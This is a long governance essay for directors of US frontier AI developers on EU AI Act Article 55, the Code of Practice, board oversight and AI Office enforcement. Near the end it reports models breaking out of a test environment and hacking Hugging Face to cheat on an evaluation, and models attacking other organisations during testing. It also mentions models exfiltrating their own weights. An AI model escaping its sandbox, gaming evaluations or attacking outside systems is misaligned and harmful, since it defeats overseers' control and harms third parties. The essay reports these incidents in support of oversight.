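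The signatory must add any other attackers it expects, but the Code does not name foreign intelligence services. Directors of a leading developer should ask whether the Security Goal covers these services, since several governments probably want to obtain its best model.

An appendix lists specific security measures, such as encryption, background checks and a register of every device that stores the weights. A signatory can substitute a different measure if it achieves the same objective and the Model Report explains why. A signatory needs independent external security reviews only if its own expertise is inadequate, but staff who lack that expertise may not recognize the gap. A board can avoid that problem by ordering external reviews at regular intervals. None of the commitment applies to a model less capable than one that anybody can already download.

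### Who is responsible under Commitment 8

Article 55 does not mention boards or committees. Recital 114 comes closest, giving "accountability and governance processes" as an example of risk management. The Commission's guidelines go slightly further and refer to the "governance mitigations required under Article 55(1)". A company outside the Code should therefore expect to have to explain who is in charge of systemic risk, but only Commitment 8 of the Code describes a governance structure.

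The commitment uses the European term "management body", meaning the part of a company that both runs the business and supervises those running it. Some European companies split these functions between two boards. In a Delaware corporation, the directors supervise and the senior officers run the business, so the management body "in its supervisory function" most naturally means the directors, and "in its executive function" the senior officers.

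Measure 8.1 divides the work into four responsibilities. A signatory is presumed to have complied with the measure if it assigns them in the following way, as appropriate to its models' risks.

The company assigns oversight of its risk processes to "a specific committee" of the supervising directors, such as a risk or audit committee, or to "one or multiple suitable independent bodies". A small company can assign it mainly to one director.

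Ownership means managing the risks and the response to incidents. It belongs to the executives whose work creates the risks, such as the head of research or of product, who assign parts of it to the managers below them. The drafters evidently wanted to stop a head of research from treating safety as another department's problem.

At least one senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work, including by conducting risk assessments. This person "must not also be responsible" for research, product development or any other core activity that may produce the risk.

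Assurance means telling the overseeing body whether the arrangements are adequate. Someone such as the head of internal audit is responsible for it, with support from an audit function and, where appropriate, outside reviewers.

Under Measure 8.2, the directors and senior officers must oversee whether the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because safety teams compete for the same chips as the teams training the next model. Under Measure 8.3, signatories must promote "a healthy risk culture". Examples include leaders who explain the Framework to staff, pay that does not reward excessive risk-taking, anonymous surveys on whether staff feel able to raise concerns, an annual reminder of the whistleblower policy, and no retaliation against people who take well-founded concerns about systemic risk to the authorities.

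The phrase "suitable independent bodies" in Commitment 8 allows a signatory to give oversight to a council outside the board, and the Code does not define what makes such a council independent. This matters to a Delaware director because the Delaware Supreme Court, in the Blue Bell case, looked at what the board itself had done. A company could therefore satisfy Commitment 8 with a diligent internal council while its directors heard nothing about Article 55. A board committee would satisfy both Commitment 8 and Delaware law, and it's hard to see why a large developer would choose anything else.

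### Who oversees systemic risk at three developers

*Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compares the leading companies' oversight arrangements. At Google, internal councils such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council review and approve the plans for responding when a model becomes dangerously capable. Their members probably understand the science much better than Alphabet's directors do, but that knowledge protects the directors only if somebody passes it on to the board.

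According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust review risk determinations, safeguards and decisions to release models under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy is voluntary, and Anthropic's page on voluntary commitments explains that it reflects what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from current regulation. Anthropic covers legal requirements in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it announced in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). A board that studies only the voluntary policy could miss a breach of a European deadline, even if it is well informed about catastrophic risk.

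OpenAI's structure is the most complicated. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI (2025) told governments that the committee could delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns. The committee has apparently used that power, which is better evidence of working oversight than most companies can offer. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that follows OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had delayed releases.

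OpenAI's framework of May 2026 instead names an Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, as the provider of these models in the EU, and gives that subsidiary's directors oversight of systemic risk "for EU purposes". Material changes to the framework also go to the Safety and Security Committee, now a committee of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The passages on oversight and approval do not mention the board of OpenAI Group PBC, the Delaware corporation whose shareholders could sue.

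This is less worrying than it looks, because the two boards have largely overlapped, and directors who sit on both know what either board has been told. Naming an Irish provider also makes sense under the Act, since a provider inside the Union does not need to appoint a representative there. But a shareholder who asks what the corporation's own directors received about Article 55 could be told that an Irish board and a charity's committee dealt with it. OpenAI could easily fix this by sending the same papers to the corporation's board and recording the discussion in its minutes.

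### A monitoring plan

Neither the Code nor Delaware law sets how often directors should hear about Article 55. The table gives one reasonable plan for a company that sells frontier models, based on the Code's cycle of releases, six-monthly updates and yearly assessments.

| Duty | What the board or its committee receives | From whom | How often | What should bring it up between meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
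| Evaluate the model | Results for each of the four named risks, time allowed for testing, tests that staff shortened or skipped, external evaluators' own reports | Head of evaluations, with external evaluators available to directors | Before each major release, and every six months | A model reaches a new risk tier, or an external evaluator disagrees with the company or withdraws |
| Assess and mitigate risk | The decision on whether risk is acceptable, its reasons and any dissent; the yearly Framework assessment with every departure from the Framework | The executive who monitors risk and does not run research or product | Before each major release; Framework assessment every year | Management wants to release over a safety objection, or a condition in the Model Report no longer holds |
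| Report serious incidents | A log of incidents and near misses, including those that management decided not to report, with the date on which staff first knew | General counsel and head of incident response | Every quarter | Any incident that may need a report to the AI Office |
| Secure the model | The Security Goal, results of simulated attacks, serious weaknesses still open and their age | Chief information security officer | Every six months | Suspected theft of weights, or a model that gets out of its test environment |

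At least once a year, the head of internal audit should report separately to the board, without management present, on whether the other reports are accurate. That meeting is also a good time for the board to ask whether the safety and security teams got the staff and computing power they requested.

An American provider's representative in the Union is also a source of warnings. Article 54 requires the representative to verify that the company has fulfilled its Article 55 duties. If the representative has reason to think the company is breaking the rules, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why. Directors should see the verification every year and hear of a threatened resignation the same day. A representative that is a subsidiary of the developer will find it harder to resign, which makes its verification less reliable.

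The table's rows follow Article 55, so they also apply to a company that has refused the Code, though it will need other documents in place of the Framework and Model Report. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could help with drafting. It draws mainly on the Code and has sections on responsibilities, resources and risk culture.

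Whichever committee takes the plan on, management needs a standing instruction to bring these subjects to it, which Blue Bell's managers never had.

### One release from start to finish

Suppose an American signatory plans a new flagship model. On 1 February 2027, before the main training run, its engineers estimate that training will take 4.0 × 10^25 operations, four times the threshold. The company must notify the Commission by 15 February, giving the estimate to two significant figures and explaining how the engineers reached it. The general counsel tells the board committee that the company has sent the notice.

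If the company notifies on the last permitted day, it must confirm its Framework by 15 March. It already has one from an earlier model, so staff propose an update, and the committee asks what has changed and whether the company followed the old version. The company confirms the update on 15 March, and the AI Office receives it by 22 March.

Training ends in June. Internal and external evaluators test the model from 5 to 30 July, a period of 20 business days. They find that it has reached a higher tier for cyber offence. The finding goes to the committee chair at once, because the Framework requires stronger safeguards at that tier and management wants to release the model on 1 September. Any change to the Framework needs confirmation by 18 August, two weeks before the release.

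The committee meets in mid-August. It reads the external evaluators' report as well as management's summary, and asks the executive who monitors risk whether anybody on the safety team objected. It does not need to repeat the engineers' analysis. Management adds safeguards, the evaluators test the model again, and the company decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company delivers the Model Report to the AI Office on 1 September, when the model goes on sale. It could have delivered the full version as late as 22 September if the AI Office had agreed and the company had provided an interim report.

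On Thursday 7 October, the company's security staff learn that criminals probably used the model to break into a hospital network. They suspect a serious cybersecurity breach, so the initial report is due by Tuesday 12 October. The board does not meet again until November, but under the plan, the general counsel phones the committee chair that day, and the committee receives a copy of the report when the company sends it to Brussels.

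The directors should not try to approve the report, since collecting signatures over a weekend could make it late. They should ask instead about the steps that follow it. If the attack shows that the new safeguards don't work, the company has to update the Model Report and may have to reassess its Framework well before the yearly deadline. If the company submitted the initial report on 12 October and the incident is still unresolved, another report is due by 9 November. If the company resolves the incident on 19 November, the final report is due by 18 January 2028.

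### How such a system fails

A company can have every document in the plan and still leave its directors uninformed.

A board can fall short by approving a good Framework and never checking whether staff follow it. The company may also reorganise without updating the document. *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public database of AI incidents, reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. The framework OpenAI had published in May lists a Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it. The new arrangement may work at least as well as the old one. But signatories have to keep the Framework's description of responsibilities up to date, and a director who approved it in May should have asked in August who now does each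 job.

The Code's yearly assessment of adherence should reveal this kind of drift, but only if someone looks for it. If the assessors find no departures from a complicated Framework in a year of several rushed releases, they have probably been careless. Directors can test the assessment by choosing one release and asking for the evidence behind each step: when testing began and ended, who accepted the risk, and what the external evaluators wrote before anyone summarised it.

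Incident reports can also stop at management, usually without anybody intending to hide them. OpenAI describes a plan under which staff assess how severe an incident is and notify "appropriate internal teams", but that part of its framework does not mention directors. Some filtering is unavoidable, because most incidents at a company with hundreds of millions of users are trivial. But a rule that directors hear only about incidents the company reports to the AI Office is dangerous, because management then decides what both the regulator and the board learn, using the same judgment and with the same incentive to call a borderline case minor. The log in the monitoring plan therefore includes incidents that management chose not to report. It also records when staff first knew of each incident, so that directors can see how long the news took to reach them.

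Commitment 8 bars the executive who monitors risk from also running research or product. The remaining weakness is that it does not as explicitly bar the same team from monitoring risk and then assuring the board that the monitoring is sound. A safety team that designs the evaluations, runs them and certifies them to directors is unlikely to find mistakes it missed the first time, even if everyone involved is honest. The published part of OpenAI's framework mentions legal and compliance reviews but does not name an internal auditor, so its directors would need to ask who checks the safety team's work.

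External reviewers give the board an independent view only if it can hear from them directly. If management chooses the evaluator, sets the questions, pays the fee and summarises the findings, the directors are in effect getting another management report. A board committee could instead approve the appointment and meet the evaluator without management present for half an hour before each major release.

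## Signing the Code, signing one chapter, or refusing

A company can join the Code of Practice without its directors voting on it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider signs by emailing a form to the AI Office, and anyone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, may sign. There is no deadline, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. Directors should still know what management chose and why, because the choice determines what evidence the company needs to show that it complies with Article 55.

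### What a signature changes in European law

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the AI Act let a provider rely on a code of practice to demonstrate that it meets its duties. A provider that doesn't rely on one must show that it has other adequate means of complying. Article 53 contains the documentation and copyright duties shared by all providers of general-purpose models.

Signatories mainly gain a more predictable regulator. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that the Commission will focus on monitoring whether signatories follow the Code, and that signatories will benefit from greater trust. A signatory therefore knows roughly what the AI Office will ask. It may also have some influence over which answers the AI Office accepts, since the Commission says that a taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office,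 works on applying the Code consistently.

The Code acknowledges in its opening pages that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, and Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* gives companies the same warning. In principle, the Commission could find that a signatory had followed every measure and still broken Article 55. Such a case would be awkward to bring, because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have both confirmed that the Code is adequate. Signatories are more likely to face enforcement action for not following the Code.

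The European Commission promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026. If managers told the board in 2025 that some commitments would take time, the directors should by now have heard that the work is finished.

Article 55(2) also lets providers rely on a code only until a European harmonised standard is published, and the Commission calls the Code a temporary tool. The AI Office will review it at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. A board that approved signing in 2025 should expect to decide again whether to sign any new version.

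A company that does not sign the Code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet the Act's requirements. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that such companies may receive more requests than signatories for information and model access throughout each model's life, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

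A signature can also affect the size of a fine, though it is unclear by how much. Under *Article 101* of the Act, the Commission "shall" take account of commitments "made" in a code of practice when it sets a fine. In its guidelines, however, the Commission wrote that it "may" treat commitments "implemented" in line with the Code as a mitigating factor, which makes this consideration optional and limits it to commitments the company has kept.

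The Act prevails over the guidelines, but it doesn't require a lower fine. A company that kept nearly all its commitments but missed one deadline would have a good argument for a reduction, but one that signed the Code and ignored it would have a poor argument. The Commission might cite that broken promise as evidence that the infringement was intentional.

### Whether the Code is positive law

The Code of Practice is not positive law as *Freedman* defines it. That definition begins with the word "codes", but the court meant enacted codes, such as a tax code. No court enforces the Code of Practice, and the European Commission says that it imposes no obligations and does not extend those in the Act.

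Two Delaware cases about hacking show how judges treat voluntary standards. In *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson* (2021), a pension fund sued the directors of the hotel company Marriott. Marriott had bought a rival, Starwood, in 2016, and discovered two years later that hackers had been inside Starwood's reservation system since before the purchase. In February 2017, the board had learned that Starwood's rules did not require compliance with the payment card industry's security standard. The fund argued that this gap was a warning of illegality.

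Vice Chancellor Lori Will of the Delaware Court of Chancery disagreed. The card companies wrote that standard and banks impose it by contract, but no law requires it. She held that breaching a non-binding industry standard is not the same as directors knowingly letting the company violate positive law.

The facts of the other case were worse for the directors. SolarWinds sold software for managing computer networks, and Russian hackers hid malicious code in its updates, affecting up to 18,000 customers. The share price fell by almost 40%. One of the company's passwords had been "solarwinds123". According to the complaint, one board committee heard a briefing on cybersecurity in February 2019, but the full board did not discuss the subject between the company's IPO in October 2018 and the discovery of the attack in December 2020.

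In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for such a company, but he dismissed the shareholders' suit. Their best evidence of a legal duty was guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Glasscock read as covering what listed companies disclose about cybersecurity, not how they manage it. The shareholders also cited a New York Stock Exchange guide but had not alleged that it was binding. He held that neither document established positive law on cybersecurity. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in May 2023 for the same reasons.

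As with these documents, a shareholder who proves only that a developer skipped one of the Code's measures has almost certainly not proved that the developer broke the law, even if the developer had signed the Code.

But the AI Act gives the Code a role that no statute gave the card industry's standard. If a signatory stops using external evaluators to save money and puts nothing in their place, it no longer follows that part of the Code, and under Article 55(2) it must show in some other way that its evaluations are adequate. If it cannot, it may be in breach of Article 55 itself, which a Delaware court would probably treat as positive law. A plaintiff should therefore plead a breach of Article 55 and use the departure from the Code as evidence.

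The fund in the Marriott case similarly argued that directors who knew about the gap in Starwood's card security must have known that the company fell short of American consumer protection law, which requires reasonable data security. Will rejected this because the complaint did not show that the directors knew what the law required, let alone that Marriott was violating it. An AI developer's directors would find that defence harder to use. The Safety and Security chapter cites Article 55 beside every commitment, so a director who has read it knows which law the company might violate by departing from one.

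The SolarWinds decision also protects directors less than it might seem to. Glasscock gave three reasons for dismissing the suit: the shareholders had not credibly alleged that the company broke the law, the board had at least a minimal reporting system, and the warnings were not clear enough to imply bad faith. Article 55(1)(d) requires adequate cybersecurity for the model, so if a model were stolen, the developer's directors could not count on having had no legal duty to protect it. Glasscock also doubted that a board is sufficiently connected to a crime committed by outsiders, but that doubt has less force when the law requires the company to guard against the crime. The second and third reasons would still be available, and either could defeat the claim.

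A footnote in the Marriott opinion helps with the earlier question of whether foreign law counts. In October 2020, Britain's data protection regulator fined Marriott £18.4 million under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Will wrote that the complaint had no specific facts suggesting that the directors had intentionally violated the regulation or knowingly let violations continue. She did not suggest that European law was irrelevant to their duties. The parties had not briefed the point, so it carries little weight as precedent. But as in *Qualcomm*, a Delaware judge treated a foreign violation as something that could matter if the directors had known about it.

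### What directors may decide for themselves

Glasscock wrote that, without a statutory or regulatory obligation, deciding how much effort to put into preventing crime means evaluating business risk, "the quintessential board function". Whether to sign the Code is this kind of decision, because the Act allows either choice. A court has no reason to second-guess a board that honestly prefers one of them. But directors have no discretion over whether to comply with Article 55, because they may not disobey a clear legal obligation.

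Refusing the Code is harder to classify when a board's emails show that the directors did not want to pay for proper evaluations and doubted that the Commission would notice. Refusing is lawful, but here it is part of a plan to break Article 55. The definitions of bad faith that Glasscock quotes include acting "with the intent to violate applicable positive law", from the Delaware Supreme Court's 2006 decision in the Disney litigation. A shareholder could bring a business-plan claim, and the board could not defend itself by saying that the Code was voluntary.

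A board that approves signing the Code for publicity, knowing that the company will not do the work it requires and has no other means of complying, is in no better position than a board that refuses to sign to avoid that work.

Article 55 also leaves room for judgment, because some ways of evaluating and securing a model cost more than others. Directors may consider cost when choosing among them, but they may not refuse to comply because of the cost.

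A company's chief executive or policy team might refuse the Code without telling the board. The directors are unlikely to be personally liable for that alone, because mere inattention is not bad faith. The danger comes later, because directors who don't know that the company is outside the Code won't know to ask what it is doing instead.

The choice of route is therefore a business judgment, as long as the directors intend the company to comply whichever one they choose. The minutes should record that intention clearly.

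### Signing the whole Code

A signatory's yearly assessment must list every departure from its own Framework. Some will be trivial, such as a staff training session held a month late. Others, such as releasing a model before the planned tests were finished, could mean the company broke the law. For each departure, the directors should ask what the company did instead and whether that satisfied Article 55. The general counsel should answer the second question in writing, since the engineers who compiled the list may not know.

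The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, can help directors understand how the regulator reads the Code's rules on responsibility. It interprets Commitment 8, on who manages systemic risk, as lawyers interpret legislation, by looking at the wording, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose. It also includes a detailed checklist for assigning responsibilities.

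Neither the checklist nor the Code is enacted law. But a board committee could go through the checklist in one meeting, and if the AI Office later asks about the company's arrangements, the Office's staff will quite possibly use the same checklist.

A signatory's board also needs to watch what the company says publicly about the Code. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, that OpenAI had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work aligned with the Code. Customers and investors find such statements useful, and a company that has done the work has good reason to publish them, but they become dangerous if the company changes its practice without updating them.

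In a separate case, the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of information security in 2023, partly over a statement on the company's website about its security practices. A federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case in July 2024 but let the claims about that statement proceed, because the SEC had plausibly alleged that the company's passwords and access controls were much worse than it had told the public. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether there had been a fraud. Weak controls that had broken no law in the Delaware case led to a fraud claim here because the company had described them as good.

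California's 2025 law on frontier AI creates a similar problem. As enacted, it requires the largest developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish under it, and it forbids materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. If a company uses one framework for both California and the EU, departing from it could violate California law as well as the voluntary EU code.

A company can safely publish "We have signed the Code" as long as it remains true, but "We comply with the Code" is much riskier because it covers every commitment on every day the sentence stays on the website. Whoever keeps the list of departures should check claims of compliance before the company publishes them, and again after each yearly assessment. If an investor filing mentions the Code, the directors should see the list before they sign the filing.

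### xAI and the single chapter

xAI announced its decision in a post on X on 31 July 2025. It said that it supported AI safety and would sign the Safety and Security chapter. It also said that other parts of the Act and the Code would do serious harm to innovation, and that the copyright provisions were an overreach.

The chapters on transparency and copyright cover Article 53, and only the Safety and Security chapter covers Article 55. The European Commission says in its guidelines that a company that opts out of a chapter loses the Code's benefits "in that respect". xAI can therefore still rely on the Code for all four Article 55 duties. A director of xAI or its parent should receive the same reports on evaluations, risk, incidents and security as a director of a full signatory such as Google or Anthropic.

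xAI has to show for itself how it complies with Article 53, including the duty to give information to companies that build on its models. Full signatories can use a standard form for their technical documentation. xAI can design its own form, but it has to explain why it is adequate. The Commission has issued a template for the public summary of training content.

Copyright will probably be the hardest part, because xAI objects to it most strongly. Much of what a developer might dislike comes from the Act itself, which requires a policy for identifying and respecting the wishes of copyright holders who have used their right under a 2019 directive to opt out of having their work mined for data. By refusing the copyright chapter, xAI avoided the Code's particular methods, but it must still meet this requirement. It now needs evidence that its own methods work, and if a newspaper or record label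 complains, it can't respond that it followed an approach the Commission has already found adequate.

The maximum fine for breaching Article 53 is 3% of turnover, the same as for Article 55. A board could easily overlook this if managers tell it that the company "has signed the Code" without mentioning that it did not sign the transparency and copyright chapters. Directors of a partial signatory should ask for a separate page on those two subjects, prepared by someone who did not argue for refusing the chapters.

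### Meta's refusal

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He objected that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also shared the concern of a group of European companies that overreach would slow the development and release of the most advanced models in Europe and hold back businesses that wanted to build on them.

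A Commission spokesperson replied that the Code was voluntary but "a solid benchmark", and that companies choosing other means risked closer scrutiny, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct*.

Kaplan was partly right about scope, because the Code is more demanding than the Act in places, for example on external evaluators. The Commission's position that the Code adds no burdens is true only because signing is voluntary. But that also makes any excess in the Code a poor reason to complain about the law, since a company that finds a measure excessive can decline it and show compliance in another way.

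His point about legal uncertainty is weaker. A company that refuses the Code must still comply with Article 55, which is far less precise, and no longer has an accepted reading of it to follow. A more persuasive reason for refusing, which Kaplan did not give in that statement, is that signing produces detailed written promises. Regulators and plaintiffs can compare the company's conduct with those promises, so a cautious lawyer might well prefer to make fewer of them.

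Refusing to sign the Code also gives a company only limited room to interpret the Act narrowly. For example, a non-signatory may still have to report the theft of its model's weights. The European Commission states in its guidelines that the AI Office considers the reporting duty to cover serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases in which a model copies its own weights out of the company. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and Meta could contest that reading, but its directors could not claim to be unaware of the regulator's position.

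Meta did sign a different European code in July 2026, which covers the marking and labelling of AI-generated content. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026), Markus Reinisch, Meta's head of public policy for Europe, presented the decision as reflecting the company's commitment to helping people identify AI-generated media. Signing that code does nothing to show compliance with Article 55, though it does suggest that Meta has no objection in principle to voluntary European codes. A board paper that said only "Meta has signed the EU code of practice" would badly mislead readers about whether Meta had signed the code that covers Article 55.

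Outsiders cannot easily judge how well Meta meets Article 55, because the Act keeps confidential what a provider gives the Commission under that article. Meta's public documents give only a partial view. Its Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, covered cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks. If Meta relied on that version alone, it would have to explain how it assesses loss of control and harmful manipulation, or why its models do not pose those risks.

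### Whether a company can stay out of the European market

A developer can avoid these duties for a particular model by not offering it in the EU, and Meta has tried something close to this. Its licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, did not let people living in the EU or companies based there use the family's multimodal models, which process images as well as text. But it made an exception for end users of products that contain the models, so an American company could build Llama 4 into an app and offer the app in France.

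That exception could undermine the whole arrangement. The Commission's guidelines accept that a developer can exclude the Union market, but the exclusion must be clear and cover the model's use in other companies' products there. A board that relies on licence terms to avoid Article 55 should get advice on this point. It should also ask whether the company uses the model in its own European services, because offering a model through an app also counts as placing it on the market. Meta launched its AI assistant in its European apps in March 2025.

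Older models can also bring a company within the rules. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. If Meta still offers that model in the EU, Meta must bring it into compliance by 2 August 2027.

Developers cannot avoid the systemic-risk duties by making the weights public either. The Act exempts some free and open-source models from the documentation duties and from the need for a representative in the Union, but not models with systemic risk. Even smaller models released under Meta's Llama licences would have trouble qualifying, because the licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence. The Commission considers that a licence with this kind of restriction is not open source under the Act.

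### What a board needs if the company refuses

A company outside the Code needs a document that compares its own measures with Article 55. It would naturally take the four duties in turn and state, for each, what the company does, who is responsible, what evidence exists and why that is enough. The Commission will most want that last explanation, which a list of safety projects does not provide.

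The next step is to compare those measures with the Code's, as the Commission suggests. On external evaluation, for example, the company might report that an internal team tests every major model, does not answer to the head of research, and had six weeks to test the latest release. The Code would usually require independent external evaluators as well. The company could argue that internal testing is enough because the recitals allow it, and support this by showing how often the team's findings have delayed or changed a release. If the findings have never affected a release, the argument is much weaker, and the board might decide to pay for an external evaluation.

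For some measures, the company will find that it has nothing comparable to what the Code requires and no good reason for the difference. Directors who read this in a written gap analysis will know where the company may be breaking the law. Marriott's directors won partly because the complaint did not show that they knew of any violation. Directors who read a gap analysis and then leave a serious gap open for a year cannot expect the same result.

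Avoiding the exercise would still be foolish. The company has to explain itself to the AI Office anyway, and a board that deliberately stayed ignorant of a central legal risk would invite the inference of bad faith that the court drew in the Blue Bell case. The sensible response is to give each gap a deadline and a responsible executive, and to have the committee check progress every quarter until the gap is closed.

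The board also needs legal advice on the gaps, preferably from independent lawyers qualified in a member state. They know EU law better than American counsel, and their advice may be easier to keep confidential. In European competition investigations, the Commission must respect the confidentiality of advice from independent lawyers entitled to practise in the Union, but not advice from in-house lawyers. The courts may well apply the same rule under the AI Act. The candid legal memo should therefore be separate from the gap analysis the company intends to send to the Commission.

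Finally, the company should keep a record of its decision to refuse. A page is enough. It should give the reasons, the alternatives the directors considered and the advice they received. It should also state that the Article 55 duties still apply, and name the executive who will show how the company meets them. Kaplan's public statement would be a poor substitute, because in it he explains why Meta disliked the Code but not what the company would do instead. A note that the company will wait to see whether the Commission enforces the rules would be worse, since a plaintiff could present it as a plan to break the law until caught.

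### The three routes compared

| | Full signature | Safety and Security chapter only (xAI) | Refusal (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the company shows that it meets Article 55 | It follows the Code | It follows the Code | Alternative adequate means |
| How it shows that it meets its transparency and copyright duties | It follows the Code | Alternative adequate means | Alternative adequate means |
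| What the AI Office is likely to examine | Whether the company follows the Code | The Code for Article 55, and the company's own explanation for the rest | The company's own explanation, probably with more requests for information and model access |
| Commitments that count when the Commission sets a fine | Those in all three chapters | Those in one chapter | None under the Code, only any that the company offers during an investigation |
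| What the board needs | A list of departures from the Framework, what replaced each one, and a check on public statements | The same, plus a mapping of the company's measures to Article 53 | A mapping to both articles, legal advice on the gaps, and a record of the decision |
| The easiest mistake to make | Treating the signature as proof of compliance | Forgetting the two chapters that the company did not sign | Treating refusal of the Code as an exemption from the Act |

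A company can get credit for offering commitments because Article 101 mentions them alongside codes of practice, but these commitments come only after the Commission has started investigating.

For most boards, signing the whole Code is probably the safer choice. The company has to do most of the work anyway, and the directors can compare management's reports with a text that the regulator has accepted. Refusing makes sense for a company that has a well-developed safety programme of its own and is willing to do the extra explaining. An underdeveloped programme is the worst reason to refuse, because a company in that position will find it hardest to show alternative adequate means of compliance.

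A board can later reverse its decision to sign or refuse. A company that signs late gains the Code's benefits from then on, but signing does not erase earlier breaches. A signatory that wants to leave should have its alternative means of compliance ready on the day it withdraws, because neither the Act nor the Code gives it a grace period. The AI Office and a Delaware judge are unlikely to believe that a company withdrew on principle if it did so a week after an external evaluator reported a serious problem.

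## Responding when the AI Office investigates

Most contact between a developer and the AI Office is informal. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls its technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice". If dialogue does not resolve a concern, the Commission can request information, then evaluate the model, then request measures up to withdrawing the model from the market. It does not have to take every step, but each is normally a more serious warning to directors than the one before.

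### Requests for information

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can request the documentation that a provider must keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider must supply the information. Outside lawyers may send the reply, but the provider remains fully responsible for its contents.

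Article 101, as the European Commission publishes it, sets the same 3% limit on fines for breaching Article 55 and for ignoring a request for information, answering it incorrectly, refusing access to a model or failing to take a requested measure. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower limit of 1% for information requests and refused access, but Article 101 contains no such figure. For Alphabet, 1% would be about $4 billion and 3% about $12 billion.

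Because negligence is enough for a fine, a developer with excellent evaluations could be fined if its legal department describes them wrongly. Directors don't need to read every answer, but they should know which executive vouches for the reply and whether the engineers who did the work have checked it. Someone should also compare the reply with the company's investor filings and public statements. If the company cannot answer a question without admitting a gap, management should tell the board committee before sending the reply.

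### The requests of August 2026 and what followed

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm acts as European representative for providers, so he was well placed to know. Mondaq's date of 29 August must be wrong, because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

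Mondaq describes two sets of letters. In one, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in the informal dialogues. Borak reports more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia but does not divide them into two groups. The Commission has not published the recipients' names. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, later said it had written to all the main AI companies and all had replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

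The letters' title, "Simple request for information", could mislead a board into thinking that a reply is voluntary. Mondaq explains that the AI Office has separate powers over certain AI systems (finished products, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model). Under those powers, a company may decline a "simple" request. Article 91 has no such category. If managers tell directors that a reply is voluntary, the directors should ask which article the letter cites.

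The requests followed two security disclosures. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked three other organisations during testing. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

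Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) says Euronews reported in October that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about these incidents because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were new, since the remarks by Virkkunen quoted in the article cover the same subjects as the August letters. The evidence for a round of requests in November is better. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 6 November the AI Office asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. It also asked which models were involved and, according to Diário de Notícias, what the companies had since corrected. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some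 cases from the press.

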